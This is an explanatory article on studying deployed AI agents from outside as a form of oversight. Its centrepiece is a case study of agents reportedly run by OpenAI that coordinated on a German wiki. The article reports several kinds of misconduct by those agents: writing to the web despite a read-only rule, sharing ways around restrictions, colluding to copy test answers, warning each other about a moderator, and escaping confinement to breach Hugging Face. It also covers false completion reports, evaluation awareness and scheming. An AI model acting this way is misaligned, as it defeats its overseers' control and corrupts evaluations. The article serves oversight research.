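# Observational field studies of deployed AI agents as a means of oversight

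## AI agents in public use and the ways to study them

An observational field study of AI agents examines agents at work in settings the researcher did not arrange, such as public websites, code repositories and social platforms. The researcher usually works outside the company that trained the underlying model, and may be an academic, a journalist, a volunteer, or a website owner who wants to know what has been editing the site. Such studies are relevant to oversight because AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their agents behave and choose how much of it to release, but outsiders can examine the agents' public actions directly.

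### What an agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions over many steps towards a goal. Where a chatbot would answer a question about a broken program, an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program and tries again. Definitions differ in their details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted a definition it could apply to its own usage data, and defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, includes an agent only if, among other criteria, it reliably makes at least three tool calls on its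 own and can write to a computer.

The model is only part of an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest as a "harness", code that wraps around the model, composes its prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and loops until the work is finished. The harness, more commonly called a scaffold, also holds the agent's memory, standing instructions and permissions, so a behaviour that looks like a trait of the model may come from the software around it.

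GitHub, a site that hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, offers an agent called Copilot. Suppose a volunteer on a public project asks Copilot to fix a bug. The agent works in a temporary computing environment, where it reads and changes the code, runs the project's automated tests and submits a "commit", a recorded edit to the project. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the commit lists Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author. It also links to a log of the session, which shows the tools the agent used and what GitHub calls its "internal reasoning". Anyone with access to the repository can open the log. GitHub announced the link from commits to logs in March 2026, in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*.

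That one commit involves several parties. The developer trained the model, and GitHub made the scaffold. The volunteer is the operator, the person who set the agent running and is answerable for it. The commit also affects people who had no say in it: the other maintainers who must review the change, and everyone whose software depends on the library.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. But most of the agents in the Index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model that another company trained. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, business software that lets customers configure their own agents on top of OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. When such an agent does damage, each party has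 seen a different part of what happened.

An agent operates in public when its actions leave traces that people other than its operator and developer can read, such as posts, edits, code contributions or entries in a website's server log. This definition covers released products such as Copilot. It also covers a company's own research agents if they reach the open internet, whether the company gave them web access or they left a closed test environment. Both had happened by September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers believed one group of agents, which had left messages on a German-language wiki and other public sites, had permission to use the web, while a separate group had escaped confinement before breaching the AI company Hugging Face. These agents were harder to identify than Copilot, whose commits are labelled. Volunteers who looked for more such sites could read what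 the agents had posted but mostly could not tell who was running them, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounted.

### Four ways of studying agents

Field studies are one of four common ways to learn how agents behave. The four differ in who sets up the situation, who can publish, and who can read the reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers or acts.

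| Way of studying | Who controls the conditions | Who sees the reasoning text | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Internal monitoring | Users and operators, within limits the developer sets | The developer | The developer |
| Staged deployment | The researchers who run the agents | The researchers, as far as the model's provider shows it to them | The researchers |
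| Field study | The operator and whoever runs the site | Usually the developer alone; outsiders where a product shares its logs | The researchers |

A developer can test its own model in the same situation many times, change one detail and read everything the model wrote. But the situation is artificial, and the model may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Internal monitoring, in which a developer reviews logs from agents in actual use, avoids invented situations and works at a scale no outsider can match. Anthropic based one report on about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish from such data.

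In a staged deployment, researchers run the agents themselves in real or realistic surroundings. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents in a live laboratory setting had email accounts, persistent memory, file systems and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some helpfully and some as adversaries. In several of the paper's eleven case studies, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The researchers could tell because the machines were theirs. Other projects run much longer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists AI Village, in which agents pursue open-ended goals for months, at a cost of roughly $50,000 a year, with people involved only in the set-up. Still, the researchers choose the models, the tools and who the agents interact with. The eleven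 cases were chosen to represent what went wrong in one laboratory, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they are among agents that other people run.

A field study of Copilot would start from existing commits, and its strength as evidence is that they were made for people who had a bug to fix and no interest in the research. But the researcher cannot rerun a commit with one instruction changed, cannot see private projects, and depends on GitHub for whatever the session logs contain. GitHub's openness is not typical. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 10 give users detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, and 6 show summarised reasoning without the detail of the tool use. The Index's *Claude Code* entry describes the visible reasoning as summarised, so even an operator may be reading a shortened version.

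### How little developers disclose

Outside observation matters more when developers publish little of what they know, and the Index is the best available measure of what they do publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information on each of the 30 agents in documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and correspondence with the companies, but did not test the agents. Eight of the items concern safety and evaluation, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The share missing was highest for agents that businesses use to automate their workflows (66%) and lowest for chat products with tools (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight items.

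Some of the missing entries are basic. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Four had their own system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety evaluations. The others had at best a card for the underlying model, which is a poor substitute when the risk depends on the tools and permissions that the scaffold adds. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

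An empty entry does not prove that a company ran no tests; the researchers recorded "none found" separately from confirmed absence. For someone outside the company, the practical result is much the same. The Index is also limited to the situation on 31 December 2025, and its selection rules exclude specialised coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot, and agents that companies use only internally. The researchers note that even less is known about these internal agents.

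### Counts, rates and propensities

Suppose a researcher searches a year of public commits for cases where an agent deleted a failing test instead of fixing the fault the test exposed. The search finds 12 cases for agent A and 3 for agent B, so A looks four times worse by raw count.

A rate divides the count by the number of occasions on which the behaviour could have occurred. If A made 60,000 commits and B made 1,000, the rates are 0.02% and 0.3%, and B looks fifteen times worse. But an agent can delete a failing test only where a test fails. Suppose tests failed in 1,200 of A's commits and 600 of B's. The rates become 1% and 0.5%, and A looks twice as bad as B. All these figures are correct, but only the last pair comes close to what the researcher wanted to know.

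The researcher wanted to know the agent's propensity, meaning how likely it is to behave this way when it has the chance. One confirmed case shows that the agent can behave this way, but its propensity is harder to establish because it varies with the circumstances. A's 1% reflects the projects and instructions that A's operators happened to supply. If many of them told the agent to get the tests passing by any means, those instructions account for part of the 1%. The distinction between capability and propensity matters for safety because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity, a tendency of an AI to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

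Companies hold most of the reliable denominators needed to calculate failure rates. Anthropic can look up how many of its 400,000 sessions included a failed test, while an outsider counting bad commits has to estimate the denominator. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so reported mishaps could easily have doubled over the same period without any change in the rate.

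### Where the idea comes from

The case for studying machines in this way predates language-model agents. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed a field that would treat intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology", much as biologists study animals in their habitats. They objected that these systems were studied mostly by the people who had built them. Builders measure performance against benchmarks, and few have training in sampling or in drawing causal conclusions from observation. They also argued that because companies keep source code and training data secret, inputs and outputs are often all the public can see, and that even full access to the code may not be enough to predict what a system will do among people and other machines.

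"Machine behaviour" (Rahwan et al., 2019) takes four questions about any behaviour from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what triggers it, how the machine acquired it, what purpose keeps it in use, and what earlier designs and incentives led to it. Researchers can ask these about a single machine, many machines interacting, or machines and people together. Public traces are most useful for studying the two kinds of groups and for learning why a behaviour persists. It is much harder to establish what triggered a behaviour inside the model without the developer's records.

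Rahwan and colleagues used "AI agents" loosely, for anything from pricing algorithms to driverless cars, and only part of the research programme they proposed in 2019 has been applied to agents in the present sense. Experiments have progressed furthest, and the section on behaviour in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues mostly covers experiments and simulations: strategic games, tests of moral judgement and artificial societies. Observation has begun on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post and humans may only watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) examines what agents there write about, their style and tone, and how their comments and replies form networks. This closely follows the 2019 proposal to study many machines interacting in a setting the researchers did not build. However, it does not examine who runs the agents, which oversight needs to establish.

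### When observation becomes oversight

The 2019 paper compared machines to dogs, whose behavior is worth studying even though the owner is responsible if a dog bites someone. To serve as oversight, a study has to trace the behavior back to an owner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has separate terms for study and oversight. "Ecosystem monitoring" means studying the real-world uses and impacts of AI systems, and this research can go on for years without changing anything. "Post-deployment monitoring" means tracking these uses and impacts and making improvements in response, and the report lists governments and developers among those who do it.

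Observation by outsiders amounts to oversight when someone detects a behaviour, attributes it, checks it and publishes it, and somebody able to change the system responds. Suppose a volunteer's agent deletes a failing test from a calendar library. A maintainer might detect this by noticing that the test is missing. The commit names the product and the operator, so attributing the deletion to them is easy, but finding out which developer's model was running may take more work. Checking means reading the log, restoring the test to see whether it still fails, and asking the volunteer whether the deletion was part of the instructions, because otherwise the maintainer may blame the agent for doing as it was told. Publication could be a note on the project's page or a paper covering hundreds of such commits.

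The response depends on who receives the finding. The volunteer can stop using the agent, which protects one library. GitHub can change the scaffold so that deleting a test requires a person's approval, which protects Copilot's users. Only the developer can retrain the model, which could help every product built on it. An outsider who does all the earlier work well still cannot compel any of them to act. There is a little evidence on how readily companies engage. When Staufer and colleagues gave the companies in the Index four weeks to correct their entries, 23% replied in some form, and companies commented substantively on 4 of the 30 agents. They were asked to check facts, with no harm alleged, so their response is at best a rough guide to how a company would treat a report that its agent had misbehaved.

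## An example from discovery to confirmation: OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found thousands of messages that AI agents had written to one another on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. They published the messages on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026) and explained why they thought the agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed this the next day. The researchers had worked only from public traces, so we can compare what outsiders inferred about a company's agents with what the company later acknowledged.

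### The search

The four began looking after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part. They wanted to know whether other agents had been active on the internet without authorisation. They had no list of sites to check, so they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, for categories of software that an agent with limited web access might still be able to write to. Its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and they used a script to probe each category further. When they asked for well-known examples, Kimi's second suggestion among the wikis was the software that DseWiki appears to use. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their appendix describing this method.

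DseWiki is a site for programmers that is about 25 years old and that people had edited some 20 times in the previous decade. Agents added roughly 17,000 posts to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers' first count was 18,000 posts, and the remaining thousand or so were on other sites, including PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org.

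*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters article by Seetharaman and Satter, lists the signs the researchers said they used to recognise the posters as agents. The edits came faster than a person could type them. They dealt almost entirely with technical questions of the kind AI companies use to train and test models, and the posters called themselves and each other agents. A human prankster could have imitated any one of these signs, but would have had little reason to keep it up for thousands of posts on a site with almost no readers.

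The agents were easier to find because DseWiki was so quiet. On a site that gets two edits a year, thousands of new posts are obvious to anyone who opens the list of recent changes, whereas on a busy forum the same posts could pass for ordinary traffic. The search was therefore suited to finding agents only on neglected sites. It also started from a guess about where agents could write, so it would have missed agents that used other kinds of sites.

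### Rebuilding the deleted pages

A moderator had deleted many of the agents' pages before the researchers arrived. But a wiki usually stores each edit as a separate version, and these versions can survive after the page is deleted. Von Arx and colleagues used the edit history to reconstruct the deleted pages and published them on their own site, where readers can browse by day, by page or by the name an agent used.

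The reconstruction has gaps because the sites don't keep complete histories. DseWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, while Fractal, another wiki the agents used, saves those longer than 100. A few deleted pages cannot be recovered. Short messages are the most likely to be missing, which would matter for a study of how quickly agents replied to each other, since replies can be very short.

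The researchers also removed personal information and left out human activity, except for the moderators' deletions. This protects the wiki's ordinary users, but it means that the download contains only posts the researchers judged to be by agents. Checking that judgement requires the original wiki, where almost all the logs are still public. DseWiki itself has had so few human edits in the past decade that there are few the researchers could have mistaken for agents' posts. The risk is greater on the busier sites, where agents' posts were mixed with other people's.

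Willison converted the data into a searchable database within hours of its publication, and the researchers invited readers to write their own analyses.

### What happened, by date

The edit history and visitor logs give an unusually exact chronology of the case. An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates it to spring 2024, but the logs clearly show that the year is wrong.

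| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from first successful write |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | First known attempt by the agents to edit a public wiki | −13 |
| 24 May | First successful write on DseWiki | 0 |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans up | 9 |
| 16 June | Activity jumps and agents begin to message each other directly | 23 |
| 21 June | First visits from OpenAI-related addresses | 28 |
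| 22 June | Editing stops abruptly | 29 |
| 26 June | 33 OpenAI-related addresses visit the wiki | 33 |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits | 38–39 |
| 4 September | The researchers publish | 103 |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that the agents were its own | 104 |

At first the agents posted lists of links useful for their tasks. From 16 June they wrote to each other, asked for answers and pooled results. Willison puts the number of edits they made in the following week at about 13,000, roughly three-quarters of everything they wrote on DseWiki. On 19 June one agent warned the others that a moderator seemed to be deleting pages and pointed them to a backup copy.

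Publication came 103 days after the first successful write, although the posts were public throughout. The moderator noticed them after nine days but saw them as spam to clear away. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have recognised them as messages between a company's agents until late August, when researchers came looking for such messages. Most of the delay was between somebody noticing the posts and somebody understanding what they were. The 75 days from the first OpenAI-related visit to publication are a different kind of delay, because people at the company may have understood the posts from that first visit.

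### Inferring the task

The researchers pieced together the task from the agents' messages, which described their work in some detail. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by searching the web. Many concerned obscure statistics, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then 43 minutes and 30 seconds of "downtime" in which it could search and run experiments without knowing the next question.

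This format made a message board useful. When groups of agents face the same questions at different times, agents in later groups can copy answers instead of finding them, and can learn the follow-up questions in advance. The researchers called this collusion, meaning cooperation to gain an advantage in a way the developer did not intend. The agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it, and they found and shared ways around this and other restrictions.

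The reconstruction is convincing because many messages describe the same format, but it relies on the agents' own accounts, which can be wrong. The time limits, for example, are the ones the agents believed they had. Details also changed as the story spread. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the setting as probably a test of hacking ability, but the messages are about looking up statistics. This difference matters for safety because breaking rules during a hacking test is close to the assigned task, while answering a question about cancer rates doesn't require a secret message board.

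### Linking the agents to OpenAI

Four kinds of evidence pointed to OpenAI. About half the agents gave themselves names that suggested a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The agents' tasks resembled a developer's evaluations. The wiki's public logs also recorded repeated visits from OpenAI's network.

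Each of the first three is weak on its own. Anyone can type a name into a wiki, and language models sometimes misstate which company made them. Azure has many customers, and many companies besides OpenAI test agents on web research. Together they make OpenAI the most likely candidate, but another developer, or a customer running OpenAI's models on Azure, could have left a similar record.

The visits are much better evidence because an outsider could not easily fake them. SiliconANGLE reported that the addresses were on OpenAI's network in San Francisco and that the visitors browsed as a person would. Dozens of people at an AI company would have no obvious reason to visit a dormant German programming wiki in the same week unless it had something to do with their agents. Even so, the researchers presented the link to OpenAI as a belief, which OpenAI later confirmed.

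### Whether OpenAI knew

The researchers concluded from the same visits that OpenAI had discovered the message board in June and had probably intervened. OpenAI-related addresses first appeared on 21 June. The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped editing a day later. The visits peaked on 26 June, which accounted for 30% of all the activity that the researchers attributed to individuals at OpenAI.

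The logs show visits from 33 addresses in one day, so people at OpenAI had almost certainly seen the wiki by late June. The claim that they stopped the agents is weaker because it rests only on timing. The run might have been due to end on 22 June anyway, and if OpenAI did shut the agents down, the edits of 1 and 2 July need explaining. Willison notes that these edits were on a different topic, so they may have come from a separate run.

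A visitor log also cannot show what a reader understood or whom the reader told. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which could mean June or August. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face and decided to keep quiet. The first visits came 18 days before that attack began on 9 July, so some people at the company very probably knew by then. But this doesn't establish that the people who decided whether to continue other agent runs, or what to disclose, knew as well.

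### OpenAI's account

OpenAI asked to see the findings before publication, but Reuters and the researchers both declined, so the company said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed. Declining let the researchers control the timing, but it also meant that OpenAI had no chance to correct a mistake before the claims were public. OpenAI confirmed the central claim within a day.

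In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI called the episode the "wiki incident" and acknowledged not disclosing it. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote, explaining that it reported such findings in research publications. It saw the wiki case as another instance of behaviour it had already described in research on its internal coding agents and in safety notes for its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach, which it handled as a security incident because it had compromised the security of two companies. The company also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and on 16 September it published its own reporting framework.

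This distinction has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts it, since the breach had security consequences for a third party and the wiki posts looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the owner of a particular website cannot learn from a general account of how a company's agents misbehave that those agents have been writing on the site. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. Outsiders also could not have learned from the earlier publications that this kind of behaviour had reached public sites on such a scale. Larsen told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the case immediately.

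Four people familiar with the matter made a more serious allegation to Seetharaman and Satter. They said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity but had met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied that its legal team had not discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison called this denial specific and quite narrow. It addresses the allegation about the lawyers but leaves open whether anyone else resisted. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have only anonymous accounts and a company statement to go on.

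Three outside experts spent six days at OpenAI's offices that summer studying the Hugging Face breach. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July, and earlier incidents from training were outside their scope. OpenAI said the wiki activity was unrelated to the breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. The final reports on the breach appeared on 26 August and did not explicitly mention the wiki. At about the same time, researchers with no access to OpenAI found the wiki, in part because no one had limited the dates they could examine.

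### What the posts could not settle

Several of the most important questions about the case depend on records that only OpenAI has. The first is why the agents behaved as they did. In their posts, the agents traded answers and discussed their restrictions, but an agent's reasoning text might show whether it considered that writing to the wiki was forbidden or treated the restriction as another technical obstacle. Von Arx and colleagues expected this text to provide much more evidence about the agents' motives and strategy.

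They were also unsure whether the agents were being trained or tested. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. If agents scored better by copying answers from the wiki, training could have taught later versions of the model to do the same. A test measures a model without changing it, so the copying would have ended with the run.

The distinction might also explain how thousands of agents found the same obscure website. Willison suggests that, if this was training, reinforcement could have fixed the wiki's address in the model, so that new agents already knew it. Agents might also have found the wiki independently, since they were searching the same web for the same kind of site, or learned of it from messages elsewhere. The posts are compatible with all three explanations, but OpenAI could check for an effect of training by comparing versions of the model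 from before and after 24 May.

The public traces also do not establish which model was running, and neither does OpenAI's comparison with behaviour in its GPT-5.6 notes. As a result, customers cannot tell whether a released product shares the behaviour, and other laboratories cannot repeat the task on the same model.

Finally, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents there were. The posts carry more than 3,700 names, but one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. There is also no record of the agents that received the same task but wrote nothing. Writing to the wiki was normal behaviour for this model if OpenAI ran 5,000 agents on the task, but rare if it ran five million.

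OpenAI's confirmation made the attribution much firmer but did little to fill these gaps, and most of the explanation remained the researchers' best guess. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, pointed out that the company did not say when it had learned of the activity. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, noted that OpenAI did not immediately explain why it had waited.

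### The search for more sites

The published posts contained odd names and repeated phrases that other people could search for. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for them. Within hours of publication, he was sharing sites that the original report had not mentioned. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on Discord, which had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by the time Axios wrote about it.

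On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites, the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff at least 10, and Von Arx's group 23. All the investigators Reuters interviewed agreed that there were more than 10. The lists overlap, so adding the counts would include some sites more than once.

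Many of the finds were small. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up. On some text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer question. Byrd told Nolan that the new sites pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report. The DseWiki posts went unreported for 103 days, but the agents may have been writing elsewhere for longer.

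Reuters could not verify every claim, and Axios reported that much of the material had no independent confirmation. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The six sets of investigators did not provide six separate confirmations, because most of them matched new posts against the same published data and a mistake in that data could have misled them all. A match on a long, unusual string is good evidence that two posts have a common origin, much stronger than a match on a topic or a similar username. Some investigators also traced posts to Azure addresses, a check that does not depend on the wording, though Azure alone does not identify OpenAI.

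Publication also gave anyone who wanted to write fake agent posts a complete set of examples to copy, and most of the affected sites let anybody write on them. A post from after 4 September with the right kind of name and the right statistics could have come from an agent, a prankster or someone testing whether the volunteers would fall for it, and a researcher can't tell which from the text alone. The date is the best protection, because a forger in September could not have put a post into a server's records for June. Several investigators also looked for identical strings that had appeared on different sites at around the same time. But discarding everything later than 4 September would also discard any real activity that continued. To verify those later posts, a researcher needs network addresses from the site's owner or confirmation from the developer. Few owners helped at first, and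 none of the owners of the obscure sites that Reuters contacted replied.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own records and on 5 October published a list of edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all of the edits were tests and that none were on pages general readers would see. The foundation also found failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one service in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Some agents had left notes about their tasks in the tool, but Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's finding that this did not seem to have led to coordination. So agents that Wikimedia linked to the same company had used a public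 site for notes without forming anything like the message board on DseWiki. Although Wikimedia could examine its own systems in a way the volunteers could not, it wrote only that it "believed" the agents were OpenAI's.

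## Which questions field observation answers better than a developer's own tests

Public posts were enough to reveal the message board on DseWiki, but not to explain it. A developer's tests and logs also have gaps, so a researcher should choose the question first and then a source that can answer it.

| Question | Best source | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour occur outside tests? | Field study or internal monitoring | One well-documented case is enough |
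| How often does it occur? | The developer's logs | They contain the denominator |
| Why does it occur? | The developer's tests and reasoning text | The developer can rerun the case and read what the model wrote |
| Under which conditions? | Controlled tests, based on cases from real use | The tester can change one condition at a time |
| What effect does it have on third parties? | Field study | The effects appear on systems the developer can't see |
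| Does it differ between developers? | Independent tests under equal conditions, checked against field data | No developer has its rivals' logs |

### Whether a behaviour occurs outside tests

Even a repeated test cannot show that a behaviour happens in real use, because the behaviour may depend on something artificial in the scenario. If the behaviour doesn't appear in the test, that is also weak evidence that it is absent in real use, since the test's writers may not have thought of the situation that triggers it.

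OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this second problem. Staff had begun limited use of a model built to work unattended for very long periods, the same one that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI paused access after the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. Tests designed for shorter-running models give a persistent model fewer chances to go wrong.

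OpenAI found these failures by monitoring its own use, so internal monitoring can answer the question as well as a field study can, provided the company publishes what it finds. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, about a month after visitors from its network first appeared on DseWiki. The account does not mention the wiki.

Developers have also begun to search for failures that nobody predicted. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, argues that some failures arise only in the full range of real use. In the method she describes, a reasoning model reads users' responses and infers whether the deployed model did something wrong. This method seems well suited to finding mistakes that annoy users, but it should do worse at finding the failures that matter most for safety, where an agent hides what it did and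 the user leaves satisfied.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that treats a scenario as a game may do things it would avoid in a real office.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried out training meant to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Covert actions fell by up to a factor of 30 in their tests. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the researchers also found signs that the models knew they were being tested, which put the results in doubt. Covert actions may have fallen because the training made the models more honest, or because it made them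 better at noticing when they were being tested.

An experiment from April 2026 isolated one part of the problem. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate for ten rounds whether AI has consciousness. They ran 100 sessions, 20 in each of five conditions, and changed only a notice in the instructions. The notice described one of these situations:

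- university researchers were observing and evaluating the session
- unnamed observers were doing so
- an automated AI auditor was doing so, with no humans present
- researchers were the intended audience but were not monitoring
- nobody was watching

The main measure was the change, from the first round to the last, in the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio rose by 24.9% and 24.2% in the two conditions with human-style monitoring, 22.2% with the AI auditor and 17.7% with the passive audience. The difference across all five conditions was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.031). The effect on message length was much clearer (p < 0.001), and messages were longest with the passive audience.

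The same model wrote differently on the same task when the experimenters changed only what they told it about whether anyone was watching. However, using a wider vocabulary is very different from behaving better. Also, a model in a safety test has to work out from clues whether anyone is watching, and the experiment did not measure how well it can do so.

Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In related work, they found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning proceeds. Evaluators have already adjusted to these problems. When METR assessed agents inside four AI companies in early 2026, it put little weight on tests of propensity or on staged demonstrations of misalignment, according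 to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Field data only partly avoid the problem of evaluation awareness. An agent cannot detect a study that consists of someone reading its commits a year later, but it can still mistake a real task for a test. If models learn in training to look for a grader, they may look for one in ordinary work too. Real tasks and tests are also hard to tell apart. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, but could not separate real use from tests, even with the surrounding context. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security evaluations. An agent doing such a task has much the same clues. How often agents in ordinary use make this mistake is hard to establish from outside, because the belief would show up mainly in their reasoning text.

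Public traces can also come from tests. The OpenAI model described above was in an internal evaluation when it submitted its work to a public project on GitHub, and the agents on DseWiki were in either training or a test. A researcher who treated all public traces as ordinary use would misinterpret some of them. An agent working in a public repository may also see many signs that people will read what it does, which could affect its behaviour much as a notice about observers does.

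How much it matters that an agent mistakes real work for a test depends on the question. If an agent deletes a customer's files because it thinks they are props in a test, the files are still gone, and a field study that counts deletions is right to include them. The mistake becomes a problem when someone uses the count to predict what the agent would do if it knew the files were real.

### How often a rare behaviour occurs

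Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are probably rare. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote in 2025 that in the summer of 2024 he would have guessed that something related to scheming would occur in about one in a million natural runs. After newer experiments, his guess was that the rate might be closer to one in 10,000.

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each task, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/10,000 and 1,000 test runs, this gives 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The developer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

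Finding no cases in 1,000 test runs rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This uses the standard approximation that the upper limit is 3/*n* when *n* runs produce no cases. At a rate of 0.3%, ten million real tasks would produce 30,000 cases. At the true rate of one in 10,000, they would produce about 1,000, which is still plenty for anyone who can search all ten million.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble a random sample of real tasks, and they rarely do. Suppose the behaviour always occurs in one kind of situation out of 10,000 and never in the rest. A developer who tested 1,000 situations, each picked at random, would still have about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. A developer who picked one situation at random and ran it 1,000 times would have only a 0.01% chance, because every run would give the same result.

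Developers can improve these odds by designing scenarios that provoke the behaviour. If a scenario raises the rate to one in 100, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. This is a strong argument for testing, because a company can find a dangerous tendency before any customer does. However, the test no longer measures the natural rate, since the developer chose a scenario that would make the behaviour more common.

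Outsiders, by contrast, may see very few of the cases that occur. Ten million tasks may produce 1,000 cases, but if one affected user in 1,000 posts about it, the expected number of public posts is one, and there is a 37% chance that nobody posts. A single post could come from 1,000 cases, or from ten cases whose victims were a hundred times more likely to post. The Loss of Control Observatory collects cases that users have posted online, so it has only this small share to work with. The posted cases are also unlikely to be typical, because users have to notice what the agent did and find it interesting enough to share.

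Hobbhahn proposed that developers search their own stored logs instead. He would start with the company's internal use, which raises fewer privacy problems, and collect at least a million records of agents at work. Developers would look for any case where a model acts covertly, or reasons about doing so, against a goal of its developer or user. Open refusals would not count. A first pass over about 10,000 records would combine a search for words such as "sabotage" with cheap models that score each record from 1 to 100. Researchers would then read the worst cases, improve the classifiers and run them on the rest. For customers' data, he suggested tools that summarise records without exposing them. He thought a simple version would take less than a week.

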